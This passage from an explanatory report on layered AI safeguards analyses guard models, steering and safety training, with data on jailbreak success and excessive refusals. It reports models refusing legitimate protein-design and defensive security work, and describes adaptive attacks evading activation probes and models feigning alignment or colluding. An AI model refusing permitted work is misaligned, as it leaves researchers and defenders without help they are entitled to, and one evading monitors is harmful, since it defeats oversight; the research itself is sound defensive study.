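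In a smaller test, Lee and colleagues used ten answers that Jev had confidently passed but people had labelled harmful. No language-model judge caught more than one, including frontier models more capable than Jev. The ten came from models being trained against automated safety scores, so these answers may be unusually hard for any automated judge.

Shared training data is one plausible cause of such overlap. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found the same misleading association between wording and safety labels in two widely used training sets. Guards trained on these sets made the resulting error far more often than guards trained on data built differently.

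Some weaknesses vary between detectors, though. *BELLS-O* (2026) compared 24 systems that check requests and found that they caught 74% of requests for harmful manipulation on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between systems. An operator may be able to cover such a category by choosing a different detector. General-purpose models are worth considering, because *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that capable ones with a simple prompt outperformed specialised commercial products. Karne tested no frontier model as a detector, so the best available detector might miss fewer than 153 of the 344 requests.

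### Retraining a guard to discount wording

If guards have learned to treat direct wording as a sign of harm, training them on different examples should weaken that association. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and kept the other 197 for testing. Each training mix also included harmless requests. After training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard again flagged 1% of ordinary WildChat requests.

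The table gives the average of three training runs. The second column covers 105 test requests that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. The fourth covers harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | False positives on harmless indirect requests | False positives on harmless requests with alarming words | Recall on 24 other test sets |
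|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless requests | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless requests | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests from a test of excessive refusals | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
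| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings, plus harmless alarming words and a penalty for changed scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Adding the three wordings only to the harmful requests in the training data produced the highest recall, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests. Every indirect example in its training data had been harmful, so it had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Using all three wordings for harmless requests as well reduced those false positives to 1.1% and kept recall at 89%.

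Operators often try to reduce false alarms by training a guard on *hard negatives*, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Here, adding them to the balanced mix lowered false positives on alarming words by only about one percentage point and eliminated the gain on the other test sets. Adding them to the mix that had only the original wording reduced recall to 4% on indirect requests that the model answered. Karne attributes this to the examples being mostly indirect and close to a dangerous subject, which taught the guard to treat that style as safe.

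The last mix in the table worked better. It contained harmless requests with alarming words in all three wordings, and training penalized changes to the guard's original scores on harmless requests. This halved the false positives on requests with alarming words. But recall on harmful requests framed persuasively fell from 36% to 23%, still above the 8% measured before any retraining. An operator serving programmers might accept that loss, since programmers' ordinary questions contain many alarming words.

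Loosening the original guard's threshold would not have worked as well. Even when it flagged 10% of ordinary requests, it caught only 68% of the indirect requests that the model answered. Karne repeated the main training mixes on Llama Guard 3, where the balanced mix raised recall from 5% to 90%. The side effects were larger there, with false positives on requests containing alarming words rising from 1.6% to 30%. With the additional examples and the penalty, they rose to 13%.

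In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had already found that training can make guard models less sensitive to wording. They tested six guard models on paraphrased answers and trained them to give similar scores to text with the same meaning. This cut the variation in scores by about 58% and raised accuracy on a safety benchmark by about 2.5% on average. The result supports Karne's general approach, but a guard with consistent scores can still miss requests that a particular model would answer.

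Retraining one guard reduced misses much more than stacking did. Of the 88 test requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, the guard trained on the balanced mix missed 6%, compared with 78% before training. The best combination of unmodified detectors at the same false-positive rate missed 39% of all 344 requests. However, the same procedure generated the softer wording for both training and testing, so the guard may have learned some patterns specific to the language model that rewrote the requests. The rise from 44% to 55% on other test sets, far smaller than the rise from 24% to 89%, is a better guide to how the guard would handle unfamiliar requests.

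## Do steering and further safety training add separate protection?

Retraining a guard model leaves the protected model unchanged. An operator can also change the protected model, by training it further or by steering its activations while it runs. Adding a detector cannot increase misses under the any-layer veto, but a steered or retrained model replaces the old one, so it may answer some harmful requests that the old model refused.

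### How steering works

Steering starts with two contrasting sets of examples, such as harmful requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers. The developer runs both sets through the model, records the activations at a chosen depth in the network, and averages each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction, *v*. When a new request arrives, the system changes its activations *h* at that depth to

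*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the refused requests average (3, 1) and the answered ones (1, 2), then *v* is (2, −1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 2) becomes (2, 1.5), halfway to the average for refused requests.

Fixed steering applies the same change to the model's activations on every request, so the model may also refuse harmless ones. Conditional steering applies the change only when a check on the activations suggests that the request is harmful. That check is in effect an activation probe, and a harmful request that it misses receives no steering.

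Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, vary the strength with the request. They use two directions. The rejection direction runs from harmful requests that the model answers to harmful requests that it refuses. The harmfulness direction runs, despite its name, from harmful requests that the model answers to harmless requests that it answers. The system measures how far a new request lies along each direction and converts the two positions into two strengths, using straight-line formulas fitted to examples:

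*h*′ = *h* + α_r *v*_r + α_c *v*_c

The push towards refusal, α_r, grows as a request lies further on the answering side of the rejection direction. The push towards answering, α_c, offsets it and grows as the request lies further on the harmless side of the harmfulness direction. In the published formula, *v*_c is only the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the rejection direction, so both pushes act along one line.

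### What steering gains and costs

Zhao and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against seven published attacks. The table compares AdaSteer with a fixed method (Jailbreak Antidote) and a conditional one (CAST). The win rate is how often an automated judge preferred the steered model's answers to the original model's on ordinary tasks, so 50% means no loss of quality.

| Model | Steering | Attack success rate | Harmless requests not fully answered | Win rate |
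|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | None | 55% | 6% | 50% |
| | Fixed | 23% | 9% | 46% |
| | Conditional | 37% | 5% | 38% |
| | Adaptive | 8% | 2% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 59% | 5% | 50% |
| | Fixed | 30% | 8% | 43% |
| | Conditional | 58% | 4% | 48% |
| | Adaptive | 8% | 9% | 48% |
| Gemma-2 | None | 70% | 14% | 50% |
| | Fixed | 58% | 17% | 47% |
| | Conditional | 66% | 18% | 50% |
| | Adaptive | 14% | 7% | 48% |

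(The 55% for unsteered Llama is the mean of the seven individual rates; the paper's own average implies 62%.)

Adaptive steering stopped far more attacks with little loss of quality, although Qwen left more harmless requests unanswered. Without the offsetting push, Llama stopped about as many attacks but failed to fully answer 26% of the harmless requests, instead of 2%.

Conditional steering barely helped Qwen, and it weakened the model against two attacks that safety training had handled well. With steering, the share of attempts the model stopped fell from 92% to 80% for one attack and from 88% to 68% for the other.

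Other comparisons favour steering that depends on the request. In *FineSteer* (2026), fixed directions worked poorly against two attacks unlike those used to find them. A learned direction applied to every request stopped most attacks, but the model also rejected ordinary requests. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which puts a mathematical constraint on the learned steering, reports stopping over 90% of attacks on average.

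These results come mainly from tests with established attacks rather than attacks designed to defeat the steering. AdaSteer may be vulnerable to the latter because it sets its steering strengths by reading the activations, much as a probe does. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack evaded both of their probes, and an attacker who could shift a request's activations in the same way might weaken AdaSteer's push towards refusal.

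In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) try to limit the side effects by choosing the steering direction more selectively. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature represents one concept, so a developer can change it without disturbing others. The researchers compared the features for the same harmful words with and without an attack wrapped around them. They kept the features that changed consistently and steered those back towards their values in the plain request. Once the settings are fixed, the procedure amounts to adding one precomputed vector.

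Assogba and colleagues chose the features using five attacks, then tested four models against those five, seven others, and one that revises its requests in response to the model's answers. On all four models, their method balanced safety and ability better than steering the ordinary activations did. The main drawback was that instruction-following declined roughly in proportion as safety improved, while scores on a knowledge test changed much less. Effective protection often required steering tens to hundreds of features. They suggest that earlier studies found this kind of steering ineffective partly because those studies changed only a handful.

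In the same study, one form of safety training, in which the model learns to stay safe while its activations are disturbed, reached a higher peak of safety than steering on three of the models. On Llama the two were about equally safe, but steering preserved more of the model's ability. Steering could also provide more safety than an external moderation classifier against the adaptive attack. But Assogba and colleagues tested these methods as alternatives, so their results don't show whether the methods miss the same requests.

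### Why steering and safety training might fail together

Steering, probes and safety training all depend on one network's representations. Alotaibi and Ahmed give a reason to expect shared failures: a model's safety behaviour is concentrated in its choice of the first few tokens of an answer, and an input that disrupts this behaviour may also mislead a probe trained on the model's activations. None of their seven safeguards was a form of steering, but the argument applies to steering too, perhaps more strongly, because steering works by restoring that same behaviour.

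Zhao and colleagues found that the further an attack moves requests towards the answering side of the rejection direction, the less likely the model is to refuse from its training alone, and the stronger the steering must be to produce a refusal. With a fixed α, steering is therefore least likely to work on the requests where safety training is least effective. This is an example of the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, and here its cause can be measured.

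How much protection steering adds to safety training varies between models. On Gemma-2, safety training stopped at most 6% of attempts with three of the seven attacks. Adding a fixed-steering method called Surgical raised the rates for those attacks to 99%, 96% and 14%, so it supplied nearly all the protection against two of them. On Qwen2.5, safety training stopped 0%, 3% and 14% of attempts with the three attacks it stopped least often. Adding Surgical left those rates almost unchanged, at 0%, 3% and 13%.

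Measurements in the AdaSteer study also suggest that a network represents harm and refusal partly separately. Among requests that Llama answered, average positions along the rejection direction did not distinguish attacks from harmless requests. The averages were between −75 and −26 for attacks, and between −51 and −41 for three harmless collections. Along the harmfulness direction, the averages did not overlap. They were between −26 and −13 for attacks, and between 6 and 18 for the harmless collections. Llama's activations thus contained information about harm that its decision to answer did not reflect. A safeguard that used this information could catch requests that safety training misses, although averages don't show how many individual requests it would misjudge.

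Training can also change the relationship between harm and refusal. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models to state the intention behind every request before answering it. They calculated a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests. This direction was shorter than in the original model, and removing it was less effective at disabling refusals. Yet the activations for harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate. Yeo and colleagues infer that the distinction had spread across several directions.

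If further safety training weakens the direction that separates refusing from answering, steering along that direction may have less effect afterwards, even though the model has become safer. This is an inference, because Yeo and colleagues tested only the removal of refusals. Still, an operator who retrains a model would at least need to recalculate and retest the steering.

Changes made for unrelated reasons can also weaken protection. *Steering Externalities* (2026) warns that steering meant to reduce needless refusals or make a model follow a format can make attacks succeed more often. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers trained Qwen 2.5 32B to detect when it was being steered. Without steering, the original model complied with 1% of harmful requests and the retrained model with 23%. Strong steering towards compliance raised these rates to 13% and 49%.

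Deeper safety training doesn't fully prevent this kind of override. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports that steering towards compliance still had some success on a Gemma model trained to maintain refusals beyond the first few tokens. Users who can only send text cannot steer a model this way, but the result confirms that steering and safety training act on closely connected parts of the network.

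### Further training, with and without a classifier

More safety training does not necessarily add protection. Yeo and colleagues compared their intention training with ordinary further training, which pairs harmful requests with safe answers. Intention training used 100 disguised harmful requests and several times as many harmless ones. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Training | Attack that rewrites requests | Attack with a fixed template | Second search-based attack |
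|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 88% | 49% | 90% |
| | Ordinary further training | 98% | 37% | 92% |
| | Intention training | 19% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 99% | 63% | 99% |
| | Ordinary further training | 100% | 5% | 94% |
| | Intention training | 22% | 6% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Original | 98% | 86% | 63% |
| | Ordinary further training | 96% | 69% | 48% |
| | Intention training | 40% | 0% | 0% |

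Ordinary further training made almost no difference to the rewriting attack and made needless refusals much more common. All three original models already refused every undisguised request in the test, so they had little to learn from more examples of the same kind. Intention training reduced needless refusals on Llama and GPT-4.1 mini while stopping more attacks, which suggests that the content of the training matters more than the amount.

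Yeo and colleagues also tested the original Llama with a classifier, using Llama Guard 3 in one setup and OpenAI's moderation classifier, applied to both requests and answers, in another. The rewriting attack still succeeded more than half the time against either setup, compared with 88% against the model alone. The OpenAI classifier also increased refusals of harmless questions that contain alarming words. So the classifiers added some protection to safety training, but less than better training did. Yeo and colleagues don't report results for a classifier combined with the intention-trained model, so it's unclear whether the two improvements overlap. They suggest using a classifier to decide when the model should analyse the intention, but leave that for later work.

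Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, combined training with a method related to steering. They identified the parts of a model most responsible for its weakness to one attack and learned how much to amplify or reduce each part's output. They then trained the model on refusals with this scaling applied, and removed the scaling afterwards. The first figure in each cell is the success rate of that attack, and the second is the refusal rate on harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

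| Model | Untreated | Scaling alone | Training alone, 5% refusal examples | Training alone, 30% refusal examples | Training with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 42%, 29% | 13%, 66% | 21%, 51% | 3%, 80% | 8%, 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | 51%, 13% | 37%, 43% | 47%, 39% | 0%, 99% | 8%, 71% |
| Gemma-2 | 38%, 71% | 26%, 72% | 0%, 89% | 0%, 95% | 19%, 88% |
| OLMo-2 | 28%, 44% | 17%, 49% | 21%, 58% | 8%, 92% | 9%, 69% |

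The combined method's clearest gain was on OLMo-2, where it stopped nearly as many attacks as heavy refusal training with far fewer false refusals. On Gemma-2, light training alone stopped more attacks than the combined method at a similar rate of false refusals, but it reduced the score on a knowledge test from 72% to 43%, while the combined method left that score unchanged.

The method raised excessive refusals on every model, in Qwen's case from 13% to 71%, although Park and colleagues present it as keeping them low. The test requests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Park and colleagues remove the scaling after training, so the result is one retrained model rather than two safeguards that could fail separately.

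### Refusing more, or telling harm apart better

Whether combining safeguards adds real protection depends partly on how each one changes the model's tendency to refuse. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two effects. A *safety shift* makes the model more likely to refuse all requests, while *harmfulness discrimination* widens the gap between how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 30% of the time on average and harmless ones 10% of the time. Raising both rates by 30 points, to 60% and 40%, is a pure safety shift. Changing them to 50% and 5% is better discrimination, because the gap grows from 20 points to 45. A safety shift is like lowering a detector's threshold, and better discrimination is like building a better detector.

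Long and colleagues tested 28 defences and combinations of defences on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text. Fine-tuning and safety reminders in the prompt mostly made the model more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not. Rewriting the request, or having the model analyse the request's intention first, mostly made it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Random changes to the input had little effect.

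The study covers combinations of defences within each type and across the two. Its labels are easy to misread because it uses "inter-mechanism" for combinations of defences that share a mechanism. These results are for the smaller model on two benchmarks, the second of which contains harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | MOSSBench: harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
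|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| Fine-tuning | 20% | 5% | 50% | 12% |
| Safe examples in the prompt | 15% | 3% | 37% | 5% |
| Fine-tuning and safe examples | 60% | 10% | 65% | 23% |
| Safety reminder | 12% | 4% | 32% | 4% |
| Intention analysis | 7% | 2% | 20% | 1% |
| Intention analysis and reminder | 36% | 3% | 51% | 14% |
| Intention analysis and fine-tuning | 28% | 3% | 43% | 22% |

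On MM-SafetyBench, fine-tuning and safe examples together stopped 60% of harmful requests. Two separate detectors that caught 20% and 15% of requests could stop at most 35% together, and only if they never caught the same request. Fine-tuning and safe examples can exceed that limit because both influence the same decision about whether to refuse, so their combined effect can produce a refusal even when each is too weak to do so alone.

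The same effect occurs with harmless requests. On MOSSBench, this pair refused 23% of them, although the separate rates add up to 17%. The formulas for detectors that judge the same input in parallel therefore don't apply to safeguards that change the model, and their estimates can be too high or too low.

Long and colleagues conclude that combining defences of the same type strengthens their common effect, while mixing types gives a better balance. The evidence for mixing is uneven. Intention analysis with a reminder did well on MM-SafetyBench, stopping 36% of harmful requests with almost no extra refusals. But on MOSSBench, fine-tuning with intention analysis did worse on both measures than fine-tuning alone. The improvements are large, but even the best pair in the table let through 40% of harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench.

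The training data also affected how far the model shifted toward refusal. After fine-tuning on one collection that emphasises rejection, the smaller model stopped every harmful request on MM-SafetyBench but answered only 9% of the harmless ones. With ordinary instructions added to the training data, it answered 43% of the harmless requests and still stopped 97% of the harmful ones. After fine-tuning on a collection of safety discussions instead, it answered 96% of the harmless requests but stopped only 24% of the harmful ones.

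### Seven techniques and the conditions they share

None of these studies measures classifiers, steering and further safety training together on the same requests. A short search found no other study that does, though one may exist. Long and colleagues left out external classifiers and did not test steering, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack had no steering or added safety training.

Dung and Mai instead use judgement to assess which of seven general conditions might cause each of seven techniques for making highly capable AI safe to fail. Two of the techniques are safety training with human feedback and safety training with AI feedback. A third, representation engineering, includes steering. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Iterated amplification has a person divide hard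 tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable under that condition.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
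| Developers cannot or will not pay the cost of safety | no | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Models learn early to feign good behaviour | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
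| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Safety training generalises dangerously | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five failure conditions, so Dung and Mai regard relying on these three alone as risky. Representation engineering shares only two with training on human feedback. Both might fail if a model feigned good behaviour from early on, and both depend on how the model generalises. If the other marks are right, steering would still help when people can no longer judge the model's work and human feedback fails as a result.

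Dung and Mai are most hopeful about combining representation engineering with debate, which share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. This hope depends on the two being compatible. Most of the cheaper techniques fit the way companies now train models, but debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its safety in the same process, and Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general model trained with debate.

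Dung and Mai based the table on arguments about how each technique works, not on measured failures, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. A "yes" has no probability attached, so two techniques with the same marks could fail together rarely or often. Some marks also conflict with the accompanying text, which describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, and treats extreme capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI.

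Dung and Mai rate representation engineering as having little effect on performance because they see no evidence of a significant reduction, but other measurements cast doubt on that rating. Assogba and colleagues found that stronger steering made models worse at following instructions, and Park and colleagues' scaling alone cut Gemma's score on the knowledge test from 72% to 50%. Most of the conditions in Dung and Mai's table also concern what a very capable AI might do of its own accord, rather than a user seeking harmful help. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often steering would stop a request that safety training had missed.

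## How do false refusals add up across layers?

Making a model safer by steering or further training often made it refuse more harmless requests too. Detectors add false refusals of their own, and under the any-layer veto a harmless request gets an answer only if every layer lets it through. Suppose three layers wrongly refuse shares *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, then

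combined false-refusal rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)(1 − *f*₃)

If three layers each refuse 1% of harmless requests, and do so independently, together they refuse 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. The combined rate would be 1% if the layers always refused the same requests and 3% if they never refused the same ones. Independence therefore puts the false refusal rate close to its maximum, even though it keeps the share of harmful requests that all three layers miss close to its minimum.

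The identity for two layers shows why. Let φ be the correlation between the two layers' false refusals. Then

combined false-refusal rate = *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ − φ × √( *f*₁(1 − *f*₁) × *f*₂(1 − *f*₂) )

The correlation term for false refusals has the same form as the one for misses, but it is subtracted. For example, two layers might each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly refuse 1% of harmless ones, with the same φ for both kinds of error.

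| φ | Further harmful requests stopped by the second layer | Further harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 0.99% |
| 0.3 | 6.3% | 0.69% |
| 0.6 | 3.6% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The independent layer adds the most detection and also the most false refusals. Correlation multiplies both quantities by 1 − φ, so the ratio between them stays at about nine to one. An operator who replaces a correlated layer with an equally accurate independent one stops more attacks, but with the same number of added false refusals per additional attack stopped.

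The correlation between two layers' misses can differ from the correlation between their false alarms. A pair works badly when both layers miss the same attacks but raise false alarms on different harmless requests. Karne's best pair of detectors tended toward this pattern. At their original thresholds, the published counts imply a φ of about 0.34 for misses and about 0.2 for false alarms.

### What seven layers refused

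Alotaibi and Ahmed also sent two sets of harmless requests through the seven layers they had attacked. The first was 100 requests written as counterparts to the benchmark's harmful ones, and the second was 400 requests from OR-Bench, which tests for excessive refusals. These are the results for Vicuna.

| Safeguard or stack | Refused, first set | Refused, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
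| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Anomaly test | 8% | 16% |
| Early probe | 15% | 17% |
| Voting layer | 20% | 31% |
| Middle probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Safety prompt | 39% | 86% |
| At least one of the seven, tested separately | 60% | 90% |
| Expected if the seven refused independently | 81% | 97% |
| All seven assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

The safety prompt was the most expensive layer, although it did nothing to stop the main adaptive attack.

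Alotaibi and Ahmed infer from the gap between the observed 60% and the 81% expected under independence that the layers reject many of the same harmless requests. Much of that gap arises because each layer's rate includes the 8% that Vicuna refuses with no safeguard, so the independence calculation counts the same eight requests seven times. If every layer shares those eight and the layers' additional refusals are independent, the expected total is about 68%. The same correction for OR-Bench gives about 92%, close to the 90% observed. The refusals that the layers add therefore seem to overlap only a little.

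The assembled stack did worse than any of these estimates for the first set. It refused all 60 requests that at least one layer had refused alone, and 23 more that no layer had refused alone. The 23 extra refusals were possible because the safety prompt and the voting layer change what the model receives. In the stack, it gets slightly misspelled requests under instructions that encourage refusal. Detectors that only inspect requests could not add refusals in this way, because each would give the same verdict in the stack as it gave alone.

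A toy example shows how this can produce a new refusal. Suppose the model refuses when its reluctance exceeds 1, and a harmless request starts at 0.5. The safety prompt adds 0.3, and so does the altered spelling. Either one alone brings the total to 0.8, and the model answers, but together they bring it to 1.1, and the model refuses. Long and colleagues saw the same effect with fine-tuning and safe examples. Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes read activations that other layers had already altered. That seems less likely, since they describe the probes as checking the original request before either of those layers acts.

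How many false refusals a layer adds therefore depends on the other layers in use. On the first set, the guard model alone raised false refusals from 8% to 26%. Adding it to the other six layers raised them only from 82% to 83%, and cut the success rate of the main attack from 57% to 2%. An operator who started with the guard model and then added the other six layers would see false refusals rise from 26% to 83%, with no detectable gain against that attack.

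None of these percentages describes ordinary use, because both sets consist of requests that resemble harmful ones. This stack would rarely refuse a request for a recipe. Each of its four scoring detectors has a threshold set to block 1% of general instructions, so together they would block a few per cent at most. The safety prompt and the voting layer have no threshold, and their effect on everyday requests could be larger or smaller.

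The experiment on Llama-2 did not show how refusals combine. The model refused 50% of the first set and 88% of OR-Bench without added safeguards, and the full stack refused every request in both.

False refusals also depend on where a check is placed. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) study models that take images as well as text, and blame excessive refusals on guards that judge only the input. Such a guard blocks a request that looks risky even if the model would have answered with a warning or harmless advice. They propose a classifier that reads activations from the answer and flags only answers likely to be harmful. They report that it matches existing guards on detection with far fewer false refusals. The classifier suits ordinary traffic but may be as vulnerable to adaptive attacks as other probes.

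### A threshold that fails on other traffic

The middle probe blocked 1.8% of a sample of general instructions, close to the intended 1%. At the same threshold, it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the first set, more than ten times the rate for general instructions, and 15% of those in OR-Bench. The early probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.3% on general instructions to 7% on the first set, but hardly changed on OR-Bench, at 1%.

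A detector's false-positive rate applies only to the distribution of scores used to set its threshold. If scores on harmless general requests follow a bell curve, a 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Suppose one customer's harmless requests have the same spread of scores but average 1.7 standard deviations higher, perhaps because they often mention toxins. The threshold is then only 0.63 standard deviations above that customer's average, and the detector flags 26% of the customer's harmless requests.

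An operator who monitors only the overall false-positive rate can miss a group whose harmless requests are flagged far more often than other users'. Suppose 3% of a service's harmless traffic comes from specialists, and the detector flags 26% of that traffic but only 0.23% of the rest. The overall rate is 1.0%, as intended, but more than three-quarters of the false positives fall on the specialists.

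### Long sessions

Even a low false-refusal rate adds up over a session. If each exchange has a false-refusal rate *r* and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false refusal in *n* exchanges is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Over 100 exchanges, that chance is about 4.9% at a rate of 0.05%, and about 63% at a rate of 1%, which a specialist might well face.

False refusals in real sessions probably cluster, since someone who asks one question about snake venom is likely to ask another. At the 0.05% rate, a hundred sessions of 100 exchanges would contain five false refusals on average. If all five fell in one session, only 1% of sessions would be affected, instead of the 4.9% expected if errors were independent, but the user in that session would be wrongly refused five times.

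For the same reason, a rate per session is weak evidence of the rate per exchange. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats Anthropic's figure that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a switch to a weaker model. That could result from independent flags on 0.05% of exchanges in 100-exchange sessions, but equally from a much higher rate in short sessions or heavy blocking of a small group. The figure also includes correct flags.

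Refusals disrupt automated work more than conversation, because a person can rephrase a refused question, while an unattended agent may stop. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that when a language model runs a chain of protein-design tools, one refusal ends the run. With ten steps and a 3% chance of refusal at each, about 26% of runs would fail if the refusals were independent.

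### When misuse is rare

If a share π of requests is harmful, and a detector flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

share of flagged requests that are harmless = *f*(1 − π) / ( *f*(1 − π) + *r*π )

The invented service described earlier receives a million requests a day, of which a hundred are harmful. Each layer catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, independently of the other layers.

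| Layers | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are harmless | Harmless requests refused for each further harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 99.1% | 111 |
| 2 | 99 | 19,898 | 99.5% | 1,100 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 29,698 | 99.7% | 10,900 |

The last column is the most relevant to deciding whether to add another layer. Each layer refuses nearly ten thousand more harmless requests but has fewer harmful ones left to catch, so the number of harmless requests refused per harmful one caught rises about tenfold each time. These layers are independent, which is what people usually hope for.

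Lowering the false-positive rate helps more than any other change in this calculation. At 0.1%, one layer would refuse about 1,000 harmless requests while stopping 90 harmful ones, so 92% of its refusals would still be wrong. For half of them to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

The third layer may still be worth adding. Refusing eleven thousand harmless requests might be justified if the harmful one it stops would have helped somebody spread a disease, but clearly not if it would have produced an insult. The calculation does rule out treating one flag as evidence that a user is malicious.

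The examples with specialists suggest that false flags fall unevenly across users. Several flags on the same account are therefore weaker evidence of misuse than they would be if errors were spread evenly, and a rule that counts flags per account may pick out a toxicologist about as readily as an attacker.

### Biologists and security staff

In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues measured how often 19 models refused requests for help with protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three requests. Each set described the same kind of task for an ordinary human protein, for a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and for a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. They sent each request to every model five times. The table shows refusal rates for six of the models.

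| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or most tightly controlled organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | 97% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |

A high refusal rate evidently doesn't mean good judgement. Kimi refused nearly everything, while Grok refused most requests in the last column and very few in the first. Opus 4.7 refused requests about human proteins more than twice as often as Opus 4.5 did. Opus 4.5 already refused 100% of requests in the last column, so this test could not show any benefit from the stricter model.

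The comparison makes Grok look somewhat better than it should. Even the requests in the last column had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them isn't clearly correct. The test also didn't include any disguised harmful requests, and FAR.AI had little trouble breaking the safeguards on another Grok model.

Of the Claude models' refusals, 99.8% were classified as citing safety policy. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a filter with a few standard messages, rather than a model weighing each case. Refusal rates also varied widely by task. For human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10% of requests to predict a structure, 84% of requests to design an enzyme and every request to make a protein more stable. The last figure is based on only three prompts, but a pipeline that included that step would have stopped there every time.

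*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 defensive security requests from a competition in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused or gave evasive help on 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 43.8% for hardening a system against attack and 34.3% for analysing malware, but zero for analysing logs. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the differences between tasks are still informative.

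Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. Karne found that detectors missed harmful requests when the wording was mild. A safeguard that reacts to alarming words therefore both refuses harmless requests and misses harmful ones, and adding more safeguards that react to the same words would fix neither error.

Defenders who said they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't, 21.8% of the time compared with 11.6%. The statements themselves seem to have made refusal more likely, because the rate fell to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed them from the same requests. People may also mention permission more often when a task is sensitive, but that alone would not explain the drop. Some caution about these statements is justified, because an attacker can make the same claim.

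A false refusal can disrupt urgent work. Bianco (2026) reports in *The safety penalty* that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in in July 2026 when its usual commercial model refused the forensic request. Switching to an open model delayed the response. Bianco writes for the security firm Cisco Talos and uses the case to argue that defenders should control their own models, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it happens.

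### What the developers do about it

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the requests that the company blocks even though it believes they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

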